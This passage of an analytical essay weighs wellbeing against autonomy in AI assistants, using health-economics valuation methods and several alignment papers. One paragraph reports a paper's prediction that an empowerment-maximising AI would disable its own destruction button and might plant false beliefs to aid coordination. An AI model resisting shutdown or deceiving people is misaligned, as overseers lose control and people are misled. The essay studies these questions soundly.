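The curve passes through the arrangements from the earlier example, including the one in which the assistant also manages all her money ($W = 0.90$, $A = 0.10$). With a floor of 0.5, the assistant reduces her control to exactly 0.5, because leaving her any more would lower her wellbeing. At that point the slope of the curve is

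$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{0.5}{3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

so raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.51 would cost her about 0.0025 of wellbeing. Economists call this rate of one quarter the shadow price of the limit. A designer who used a weighted sum with a rate of one quarter would get exactly the same arrangement. A floor of 0.75 has a shadow price of one third.

The two designs respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose her health gets worse, and keeping any given level of control now lowers her wellbeing by twice as much. The assistant with the weighted sum cuts her control from 0.5 to 0.125, because the designer fixed how much wellbeing it may give up for each unit of control. The assistant with the floor leaves her control at 0.5, and the shadow price doubles to one half. The floor is better if the worry is that frail people gradually lose control of their lives as they need more help,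 but worse if she is tired and would gladly leave more to the assistant.

A floor also gives no weight to control above the minimum. With a floor of 0.5, the assistant would reduce her control from 0.90 to 0.50 for even a tiny improvement in wellbeing, but would refuse to go below 0.50 even to save her life. Designers can fix the first problem by giving autonomy a weight as well as a floor. The second is harder to fix, because someone would have to define which emergencies justify going below the floor.

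A shadow price measures how much is lost by keeping a limit, which is different from how much anyone values autonomy. The man's doctors gave up 27 QALYs by respecting his refusal, but they would also have respected it if the transfusion had offered him 5 QALYs or 50. The 27 QALYs therefore reflect his life expectancy, not how much the doctors value a refusal.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers think there is often no rate at which one value can be traded against another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that a person's preferences, summed up in a utility function, are an adequate guide to what an AI system should do. They argue, in part, that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be put on a single scale.

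A small improvement to one option can test for this. Suppose the woman can't decide between staying in her own home, where she runs her life, and moving to a flat with staff who would keep her safe. Someone then offers her £100 a year to take the flat. If she had valued the two options equally, she should now prefer the flat. But she may well find the decision as hard as before, in which case she neither preferred one option nor valued them equally. No utility function can represent her view, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Time trade-off would still record a point of indifference for her.

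The usual reply is that she has to live somewhere, and an observer can infer a trade-off rate from her decision, just as from an assistant's. But this doesn't show that she had that rate before she chose, or that she would be wrong to choose differently tomorrow.

Designers can take the objection seriously and still use numbers by working with a range of rates. Suppose the woman's considered views rule out rates below 0.2 and above 0.5 but don't decide between the rates in the middle. Taking over is worthwhile only at rates below one third, so it is worthwhile in one part of the range and not in the rest. A feature that raised wellbeing by 0.10 and reduced control by only 0.10 would be worthwhile at every rate in the range. The assistant could offer that feature with some confidence, but it should ask her whether to take over. She would then be settling a question that her values had left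 open, rather than just reporting a value she already had.

### Power to pursue any goal

The remaining design drops wellbeing from the objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops a version in which an AI system tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. Autonomy here means the ability to bring things about, including with the system's help, so it is broader than independence.

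The system doesn't try to find out what the woman actually wants. It considers a large set of possible goals and uses a model of how she would behave if she had each one. It then calculates a number $C_g$ between 0 and 1, the probability that she would reach goal $g$, reduced a little for delay. Her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent $\zeta$ to 2, which favours reliable options over chancy ones. Four goals that a person would reach only half the time then add up to $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, the same as a single certain goal. If she can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals, her power is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which drops to 2 bits if the assistant blocks four of them.

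For several people, the formula is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with least. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give $P = 1$. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, $P$ is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking one person from 1 bit to 0 can never be made up by gains to $2^\xi - 1$ others who also start with 1 bit, however large the gains. With $\xi = 3$, that covers seven other people. With eight, a large enough gain would outweigh the loss, so the formula protects her last bit of choice very strongly but not absolutely.

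The full objective adds up power over time and across uncertain futures, again with extra weight on the worst cases. The system favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always pick the top one, because Heitzig and Potham expect any measure of power to miss something important.

The argument for this design is that nobody has to decide what is good for her. It also leads to some sensible behaviour that nobody programmed in. Suppose the woman orders one of two irreversible actions, presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value of her goal with each step of delay. By the paper's formula, an assistant that obeys at once scores 0.89, and one that asks her to confirm scores 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers the score slightly, because she might also make a mistake while confirming. The same reasoning limits how many options the assistant should offer. If she is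 about seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, the best menu has about six items.

But every possible goal counts the same. Seeing her daughter adds no more to her power than having the television on a different channel, and if the developers list twenty channels and one daughter, the channels together count for far more. The choice of which goals to list therefore acts as a set of weights. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor choice of goals, or of the level of detail, could mislead the system. They suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have, though this brings back some of the guesswork the design was meant to avoid.

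The design doesn't rule out paternalism either, because it counts her future power as well as her present choices. Suppose that keeping her indoors on an icy day would halve her options from eight to four, a loss of 1 bit for one day. Going out carries a 5% risk of a broken hip, which would leave her with two options for 60 days, a loss of 2 bits a day. The expected loss from going out, summed over the days, is 0.05 × 2 × 60 = 6 bits. This is more than the 1 bit she loses by staying in, so the assistant keeps her in. Heitzig and Potham predict that their system would give people the means to harm themselves only if it estimated that they most probably wouldn't do so.

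Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to let people pause it in most situations but to disable a button that would destroy it, since people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. They leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable when it increases human power overall. These predictions come from simple models and informal reasoning, and the paper doesn't test them in experiments.

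OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that AI "should maximize human empowerment". It also says that people must remain in control, and treats this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so in practice it combines a goal with a limit.

### When helping one person costs another

Empowering one person can take power away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI scheduler that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team with fewer options. An assistant that booked every convenient doctor's appointment for our 82-year-old would likewise leave her neighbours with fewer to choose from.

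To study this, the researchers built small simulated worlds on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walk towards a target, which jumps to a new square when they reach it. Boxes block their way, and an assistant trained to help the user can move the boxes. The researchers measured empowerment as the amount of information that a person's next three actions carry about where things end up. If the same thing happens whatever the person does, their empowerment is zero.

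The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. The bystander's interests played no part in the training. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's goal |
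|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's target, and others left the bystander walled into a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants trained on the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps when they had that option. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants trained on empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less to gain from freezing it. The low figure of 27% may therefore be due as much to that modelling choice as to the objective. The comparison with the random assistant could also be lenient, if that assistant sometimes froze the bystander too.

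The experiment shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without being told to, and that the objective matters more when the assistant is more powerful. Real homes and offices are very different from a grid of 25 squares, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often bystanders would lose control in practice.

In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues note that the data can't show whether that is the right weight. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more protection to whoever has least power, but its $\xi$ is also a weight. Making power the goal removes the need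 for an exchange rate between autonomy and wellbeing, but requires one between different people's autonomy.

### Guidance people have agreed to

Whichever design they choose, developers have to decide when an AI system may steer people for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harm. It acknowledges that such a system could easily become paternalistic, especially if it steers people in ways they can't see or treats wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise.

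They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Their model is a client's relationship with a good lawyer or doctor, who knows more and may argue for a course of action but leaves the final choice to the client. On this view, an assistant that blocks payments respects the woman's autonomy if it does so because she asked for protection from scams, but not if it does so on its developer's initiative.

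Consent doesn't settle every case. Suppose she tells the assistant in January never to let her lend her nephew money, and in June she tells it to send him £500. Refusing overrides what she wants now, but sending the money makes the January instruction useless. Laukkonen and colleagues want people's higher-order goals to guide their immediate actions, which favours the January instruction, but she may have changed her mind. One of the neglected research questions they list is how users can meaningfully consent. Drawing on an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they also suggest that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, which would give the assistant some room to refuse her, as a good accountant might.

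OpenAI deals with the same tension in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, including human agency and care, neither of which has a numerical weight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

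Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's most direct passage on paternalism. According to that passage, a model undermines someone's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. It can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean the model should warn people about bad decisions and then let them go ahead. This makes autonomy a limit on overriding people, but leaves the model free to promote their wellbeing by persuasion.

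Users can override many of the Spec's principles, so they can partly set the balance between care and agency, but bystanders can't. Mowshowitz points out that users can now override the principle about controlling side effects. He regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases.

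Anthropic relies more on character. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and plays a large part in training them. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of the Model Spec. A model with good judgement might handle an unusual case better than any rule would, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what the model will do, or to say afterwards that it broke a rule. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so anyone who wants to know how Claude trades wellbeing against autonomy has to study its choices as well as the text.

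Even an assistant that never overrides the woman has to choose how hard it tries to change her mind. It could mention the ice once, bring it up every morning, or ring her daughter. Each step probably makes a fall less likely but also makes the decision a little less her own. A ban on overriding refusals doesn't determine where the assistant should stop, so its designers still need to know how much wellbeing she would give up to be left alone.

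## Whose preferences should set the weights?

Asking the 82-year-old woman is the obvious way to find out how much wellbeing she would give up to be left alone, but health agencies rarely do the equivalent. They let patients describe their own health and then apply weights from members of the public, most of whom have never lived in the states they are valuing. An agency could instead take its weights from people who live in those states, or from the one person whose treatment is at stake. If that person can't answer, a relative or carer could answer as a proxy.

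### People who pay and people who know

One argument for using the public's preferences is that ordinary citizens pay for the treatments in a tax-funded health service, so it seems fair that they should decide what counts as a benefit. They also have less reason to slant their answers than a patient who hopes the service will buy a particular drug. A more philosophical argument uses the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing what position they will have in it. A healthy 30-year-old who rates how good or bad life with dementia would be is in a roughly similar position, like someone buying insurance without knowing whether they will need it.

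Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 publications in *Whom should we ask?* They think the point about taxpayers addresses who should set priorities, when the question is how bad an illness is. Voters may be entitled to decide how much to spend on flood defences without being the best judges of how high the river will rise. The worry that patients would slant their answers to get more treatment also looks weak in practice. Slanting would mean scoring their own health low, but they often score it higher than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable.

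The veil of ignorance can also support using patients' preferences. Helgesson and colleagues cite Gandjour's argument, which starts from the economist John Harsanyi's version of the thought experiment. Someone who might turn out to be any member of society would want to know what each life is worth to the person living it. On this view, a healthy person's estimate of what life with dementia is worth matters only if it is accurate.

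Patients have the advantage of knowing what the health state is like. A questionnaire profile leaves out most of a person's life, and healthy people who read one tend to focus on what has gone wrong and overlook how far people adapt. They also have trouble telling severe states apart. For example, paralysis on one side may sound about as bad to them with or without the loss of speech, although being able to speak makes an enormous difference to someone living with the paralysis.

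But patients can misjudge their own state too. Some may have forgotten what full health is like, and others may need to believe that things are better than they are. Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably the more accurate source overall because they are better informed, but they don't consider the question settled. Their conclusion makes most sense if people can be right or wrong about how good a health state is. If a utility only records a preference, patients and the public may both report their preferences correctly, and an agency needs some other reason to choose between them.

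### How big is the gap?

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies in which patients and other people valued health states by the same method. The others were mostly members of the public, with some health professionals and relatives.

| Method | Comparisons | Patients' average minus others' |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 24 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | +0.04 |
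| Time trade-off | 25 | +0.05 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valuing a description | 22 | +0.02 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | +0.24 |

The overall gap between patients' valuations and other people's is small, but it is much larger when patients value their own health. That result comes from only three comparisons, and Peeters warns against relying on it. If it holds up, what people are asked to value matters more than whether they are patients, because a patient who reads a description of someone else's illness answers much like anyone else.

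Better knowledge may not fully explain the larger gap. Peeters suggests that loss aversion may contribute, because patients are reluctant to give up a state they "own".

Patients can also give lower values than the public. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia Health* cites another meta-analysis, in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to described states overall, but patients gave significantly lower values in time trade-off. When patients valued their own health, they again gave higher values. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) started from the hypothesis that measurement methods account for most of the reported differences.

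Where patients give higher values, using them would favour treatments that extend life over treatments that relieve illness, as the new UK value set does. Suppose a £10,000 treatment restores someone to full health for a year from a state that the public values at 0.60. The treatment costs £25,000 per QALY using the public's value, about £28,600 if patients value the state at 0.65, and £62,500 if they value it at 0.84. Supporters of each source say that theirs is better for patients, and each side is partly right, because higher values help patients who need their lives extended and lower values help those who need relief from illness.

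The public and service users agreed closely in the research behind ASCOT, the social care questionnaire. In *Outcomes of social care for adults*, Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012) compared the best-worst choices of 500 members of the public with those of 458 people who used equipment services. They found no substantive differences, and control over daily life was the most important area for both groups. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to weight control relative to other goods. But both groups were valuing descriptions, for which Peeters found the least disagreement, and people who use equipment services may need less help than people with carers all day.

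### What agencies ask for

NICE uses the public's values. It replaced the 1990s value set partly because the British population had changed so much that the old survey might no longer meet NICE's requirement to reflect the general population. In the United States, an expert panel on cost-effectiveness recommended in 1996 that decisions about allocating resources use the general public's preferences.

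Sweden used to be the clearest exception. Its Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) preferred weights from people in the condition to weights from a sample of the public imagining it. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*, aimed to estimate weights from people who valued their own current health. In an earlier Swedish value set of this kind, nearly every problem lowered the score less than in the British set, and anxiety or depression had the largest effect. The very worst states are hard to value this way because few people are in them at any time, and many of those people are too ill to be interviewed.

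TLV's current guidelines on subsidising and pricing medicines, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), are less definite. They took effect on 1 October 2026 and require the weights to start from patients' accounts of their own quality of life. A drug company may ask patients to value their health directly, for example by time trade-off, or have them fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. If it uses a questionnaire, it must name the value set, but TLV no longer states that weights from experience are better. A company could apparently comply by having patients describe their health and the public value it, as in England.

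### A value set for one person

A conventional value set doesn't contain anybody's complete preferences, because each respondent values only a few states. Online elicitation of personal utility functions (OPUF) produces a full table of values for each respondent, then averages the tables. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, 2026) explains the steps with an example based on the EQ-5D.

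1. The respondent places slight, moderate and severe problems on a line from 0 (extreme problems) to 100 (no problems). The person in the example puts them at 90, 50 and 30, so slight problems are 10% as bad as extreme ones, moderate problems 50% and severe problems 70%.
2. They rank the five areas by how bad extreme problems would be in each.
3. The top area gets 100 points, and they score the others by how much it would be worth to go from extreme problems to none. Here mobility gets 100, pain 80, anxiety or depression 70, self-care 60 and usual activities 40. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.29, 0.23, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.11.
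4. They say whether they would rather be dead or in the worst state, 55555. Someone who prefers the worst state marks its place on a line from being dead to full health. Someone who prefers being dead answers six further choices, which search for a state about as good as being dead. In the example this is 51255.
5. A computer multiplies the weights by the percentages and rescales the results so that the state from step 4 scores 0.

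(Dowie prints 45 points for usual activities, but the published weights fit 40, so the figures here use 40.) The formula for the last step is

$$u = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,l_i}{D}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of an area, $l_i$ is how bad the person's problems in it are as a share of extreme problems, and $D$ is the same sum for the state that is as good as being dead. For 51255, $D$ is 0.29 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.23 + 0.20 = 0.73. The worst state therefore scores 1 − 1/0.73, or about −0.37.

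In a British survey that Dowie cites, people took nine minutes on average to answer the questions. Their answers differed by age, religion and whether they had children, but all the recorded characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation, so they are a poor guide to an individual's weights.

### Using the patient's own weights

Dowie proposes using such tables in consultations. The patient and doctor would fill in a spreadsheet together, and the doctor would predict the patient's health under each treatment. To save time and effort, the spreadsheet replaces the harder questions with ratings. The patient rates how important it is to avoid the worst outcome in each area, then compares the worst state with death by choosing one of seven answers, from very strongly preferring the worst state to very strongly preferring death.

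In Dowie's example, a patient has severe depression, moderate trouble with self-care, and slight problems with pain and usual activities. The table compares that patient with an invented one who has the same symptoms but cares mostly about mood, giving 100 points to anxiety or depression and 25 to each other area. Both patients very strongly prefer death to the worst state.

| | Predicted state | Dowie's patient | Patient who cares mostly about mood |
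|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 13224 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| No treatment | 13225 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Medication | 13332 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Cognitive behaviour therapy | 13223 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The medication improves mood more than the therapy does, but its side effects worsen pain and limit usual activities. Dowie's patient should choose the therapy, and the other patient should choose the medication. Under a value set for the whole country, both would get the same recommendation.

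The spreadsheet also shows the results under the public's weights. If the health service won't pay for the treatment that suits a patient best, the patient can see roughly what they are giving up so that the money can help others. Dowie argues that agencies should use public weights to decide what to offer, and that patients should use their own to choose from what is available.

The personal scores still depend partly on the designers' choices. If a patient very strongly prefers death to the worst state, that state scores −0.43, a figure the designers picked. NICE also wouldn't accept the scores, because they come from ratings. Dowie replies that choice tasks demand too much time and concentration in a consultation, and that the scores should be compared with how doctors currently find out what patients want. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet made the comparison. Dowie's team has tried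 the spreadsheet informally with colleagues and friends but hasn't run a trial.

### The same question two weeks later

In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked people in Germany to complete an OPUF survey twice, two weeks apart. The survey used the nine-question EQ-HWB, which includes control over daily life. The results cover 73 members of the public and 147 people with diabetes or rheumatic disease.

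Only 42% put the same area at the top both times. The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure how well each person's scores agreed. It is 1 if everyone repeats their answers exactly and around 0 if a person's two answers are no more alike than two strangers' answers. They counted anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement on the weight of control was poor among both patients and the public. The correlation for the position of being dead was 0.12, although 83% of people gave the same answer both times when asked whether they preferred the worst state or being dead.

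The averages hardly changed between the two surveys. The typical deduction for a problem was 0.08 in both, and the deductions differed by only 0.004 on average. People's individual changes evidently cancelled out, so the method can produce a stable table for a group even when its members' own tables are quite unstable. Moolla and colleagues can't say whether the method, the long questionnaire or the lack of an interviewer caused the instability. They also excluded people with several illogical answers, so agreement in the full sample may be worse.

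Dowie considers this kind of repeatability irrelevant to a decision that a patient makes once. But it seems relevant if the treatment lasts for months, because a patient whose top priority changes within two weeks could end up on a different drug depending on the date of the appointment. Patients may give steadier answers if they talk them over with a doctor, but only a trial could show that.

### Which weights should an assistant use?

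The usual arguments for public weights are weak when an assistant's decision affects only its user. Taxpayers don't pay for the 82-year-old woman's cancelled walk, and if she exaggerates how much she wants to go out, nobody else loses. She also knows her own life better than a survey panel does. But she has never lived with an assistant that runs her day, so she can only imagine it, as a healthy person imagines arthritis. A trial period would give her the experience, but it might also change her standards.

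The assistant also has an advantage over a two-wave survey, because it can ask more than twice. If single answers have reliability $r$ and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ answers has reliability

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Combining four of a person's answers to the same question raises reliability from 0.40 to 0.73. If reliability starts at 0.12, it takes eleven answers to reach 0.60, and most people would get tired of the question before then.

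If she has given only a few answers, the assistant could combine them with the public average. A standard statistical estimate gives her own average a weight of $R$ and the public's a weight of $1-R$. Suppose the public's exchange rate between autonomy and wellbeing is 0.25 and she gives 0.60. If $R$ is 0.40, the estimate is 0.39, which is above the threshold of one third, so the assistant leaves the decisions to her. If $R$ is 0.12, the estimate is 0.29 and the assistant takes over. Four answers averaging 0.60 would raise that second estimate to 0.37, and the assistant would again leave the decisions to her.

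This method makes the fewest errors across many users, but it treats anyone with unusual views as probably mistaken. A woman who cares far more about control than most people would have to keep repeating herself before the assistant believed her. The method is a sensible way to choose defaults for questions she hasn't considered, but a poor reason to override her instructions. When she says she is going for a walk, she is making a decision, not providing a noisy measurement of her preferences.

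Personal weights work badly when people compete for the same thing. Suppose one therapy place is left for two patients who have the symptoms in Dowie's example and give the same points to every area. One very strongly prefers death to the worst state, and therapy would raise that patient's score from 0.63 to 0.69. The other very strongly prefers the worst state to death, and therapy would raise that patient's score from 0.80 to 0.83. The first patient's gain is nearly twice as large, though both would get the same relief from the same symptoms. The difference comes entirely from their views about a state that neither is in. Patients who knew how the system worked would also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

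A shared scheduler that allocates doctors' appointments or carers' hours therefore needs a common set of weights, and so does a council deciding whether to pay for assistants. The woman's own weights can determine how she spends her hour with the carer, but they shouldn't determine whether she or her neighbour gets that hour.

### When someone else has to answer

If the woman develops dementia and can no longer answer, a proxy may have to describe her life, supply the weights, or both. Kinghorn and Afentou (2020), in *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, studied the first task. They asked 62 members of the public to fill in the questionnaire for invented people, including a 68-year-old with dementia who lived alone and had a visiting son and a helpful neighbour. This person's average score was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen proxies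 would differ by about 0.18 on average after reading the same description.

The proxies' age, sex and own wellbeing didn't explain the differences. Discussions afterwards suggested that some proxies had tried to answer as the person would, while others had judged the person's situation from outside. Proxies also interpreted the independence question differently. Kinghorn and Afentou recommend telling proxies which point of view to take. They cite a study of nursing homes in which there was little agreement between relatives and staff, perhaps because staff compared a resident with other residents, whereas relatives compared the resident with how they used to be.

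Proxies who know the person should have more information than strangers reading a description, but their answers still tend to differ from the person's own. Kinghorn and Afentou report that proxies rated quality of life lower than the people concerned did in most studies in a systematic review. An assistant that relied on a worried daughter's answers might therefore see more need to intervene than her mother would. It would help to record the mother's weights while she can still give them, and to ask the daughter to predict her mother's answers, keeping her own opinion separate.

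### Language models as respondents

A language model could answer thousands of valuation questions in an afternoon, for far less than it costs to interview 1,200 people, but its answers are useful only as predictions of what people would say. The reasons for consulting the public, patients or the user don't apply to a model, because it doesn't pay taxes, has never been ill and won't live with the decision.

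In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's answers can be far from what a health agency would accept. They made language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used a Thurstonian model to estimate utilities from the choices. Larger models chose more coherently. But the choices of GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, whereas in standard practice a QALY counts the same whoever gains it.

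The models had to pick one option and couldn't answer that the lives count equally, which may have contributed to the result. Newer models may also choose differently. But checking for contradictory answers, as the auditors did with the English value set, would offer little protection, because a respondent can be consistent and still use an exchange rate that hardly anyone would defend.

A fair test would compare a model's answers with people's answers that can't have been in its training data. Published value sets are unsuitable because the model may have been trained on them, and reproducing the British deduction for moderate pain doesn't show that it can predict how people feel about something new. Researchers could run a better test by surveying a few hundred people about assistants that take over decisions and keeping the answers private until the model has made its predictions.

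Predicting one user's preferences is harder than predicting an average. If a model has only the information that its user is 82 and lives alone, it has little basis for a prediction, because personal characteristics explained 8% of the variation in the British survey. The model would also have to predict preferences better than a short questionnaire does. Moolla and colleagues cite a British study in which weights from OPUF correctly predicted 78% of the choices that the researchers had held back.

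People's own inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If single answers have a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect estimate of each person's underlying weight would correlate with those answers at only $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63. Researchers should therefore ask each person twice before deciding how much of the prediction error comes from the model.

An assistant with access to the woman's messages and calendar would know much more about her than her age. It could learn which warnings she ignores and which outings she insists on. But if it has been managing her days for a year, much of that record reflects the assistant's choices.

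## What happens to the weights when people adapt?

An assistant that manages the 82-year-old woman's days for a year may change her preferences. Perhaps she hated the cancelled outings in January but hardly notices them by December. If the designers then measured again how she trades off wellbeing against autonomy, they would find that she put less weight on autonomy, and they would have to decide which measurement to use. Health economists face the same decision with patients, because people often adapt to a lasting condition, meaning that how they feel about it or how they value it changes as they live with it.

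### Moods on dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed usually spend about three hours, three times a week, on dialysis, attached to a machine that cleans their blood, and they have to follow a strict diet. In a 1978 survey, healthy people guessed that a dialysis patient's quality of life was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while patients themselves rated it 0.56. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether patients really feel better than outsiders expect or only say so when an interviewer asks for a summary.

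Researchers gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients in Michigan and to 49 healthy people matched on age, sex, race and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random moments during the day, usually once every 90 minutes. At each beep, participants rated their mood just beforehand from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their mood in a typical week and in imagined circumstances.

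| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The gap in measured mood between patients and healthy people is 0.13 points and could be due to chance. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood 1.05 points below that of their typical week, about eight times the measured gap. The patients also overestimated the effect of their illness. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what the healthy people recorded, so they seem not to have noticed how far they had adapted.

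The study could reliably detect only mood differences of 0.23 or more, so a small loss of mood remains possible. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported a similar average mood on a short questionnaire. A bigger limitation is that nobody measured the patients' moods before they fell ill, so the study can't show that anyone's mood fell and then recovered.

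Mood is also only part of what people care about. Riis and colleagues mention meaning, achievement and identity, which illness might damage without worsening people's mood. *Thinking about it* starts from the observation that people will often give up a lot of life expectancy to be rid of conditions they seem largely to adapt to. Using 1,173 surveys in the United States, it found that time trade-off answers were related to how often people had negative thoughts about their health and how intense those thoughts were. Someone might have few such thoughts in an ordinary week but many when an interviewer asks what they would give to be cured.

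### Before and after a disability

Surveys that question the same people every year can show how far life satisfaction falls and how much it recovers. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, followed people who became too disabled to work, using the British Household Panel Survey, which asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. For the 61 people with at least five consecutive years of answers, average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened, and 4.1 two years later. By then they had recovered a little over a third of the loss.

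To use the whole survey, the researchers fitted an equation in which disability changes a person's satisfaction by

$$\alpha_1 D + \alpha_2 P + \alpha_3 (D \times P)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the person is disabled this year and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the share of the previous three years that they spent disabled. For someone newly disabled, $P$ is 0 and the effect is just $\alpha_1$. For someone who has been disabled throughout, $P$ is 1 and all three numbers count. People with a moderate disability could still do everyday things such as dressing and climbing stairs, and people with a severe one couldn't do at least one of them.

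| | Newly disabled | Disabled for the previous three years too | Share of the loss that fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −0.407 | −0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266 = −0.196 | 52% |
| Severe | −0.600 | −0.600 − 0.055 + 0.249 = −0.406 | 32% |

These figures come from a fixed-effects model, which compares each person's satisfaction in different years. In a random-effects model, which also uses differences between people, the adaptation disappeared, and the loss from severe disability grew slightly over time, from 0.96 to 1.06.

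The choice of model matters because people who stay disabled for years may have been less satisfied than others to begin with. In a random-effects model, that difference can look like an effect of long disability and hide any recovery. The people who became disabled did start out less satisfied, at 4.8 against about 5.3 for people who never reported a disability, so the fixed-effects result seems more believable. But some of them were probably getting ill before they stopped working. If so, part of their loss in satisfaction came before the survey counted them as disabled, and the true loss is larger than the table shows.

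The psychologist Richard Lucas used the same data sets and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee think he reached this conclusion because his methods were closer to random effects, but they say they couldn't resolve all the differences.

Later work mostly finds some recovery, though how much depends on the person and the disability. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found that the satisfaction of working-age German men recovered with time. Powdthavee, in *What Happens to People After Moderate and Serious Disability?*, looked separately at satisfaction with seven areas of life, including health, income and social life. People with moderate disabilities adapted completely, while those with severe disabilities showed little sign of adapting in any area that the disability had affected. *Personality prior to disability determines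 adaptation* (2011) found that, four years after becoming disabled, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones. A designer therefore can't apply a standard rate of adaptation to every user.

### Waiting for a cure

People seem to adapt less when they expect the problem to end. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that route waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. The change was permanent for 30 patients, while the other 41 could hope for a second operation to restore normal bowel function.

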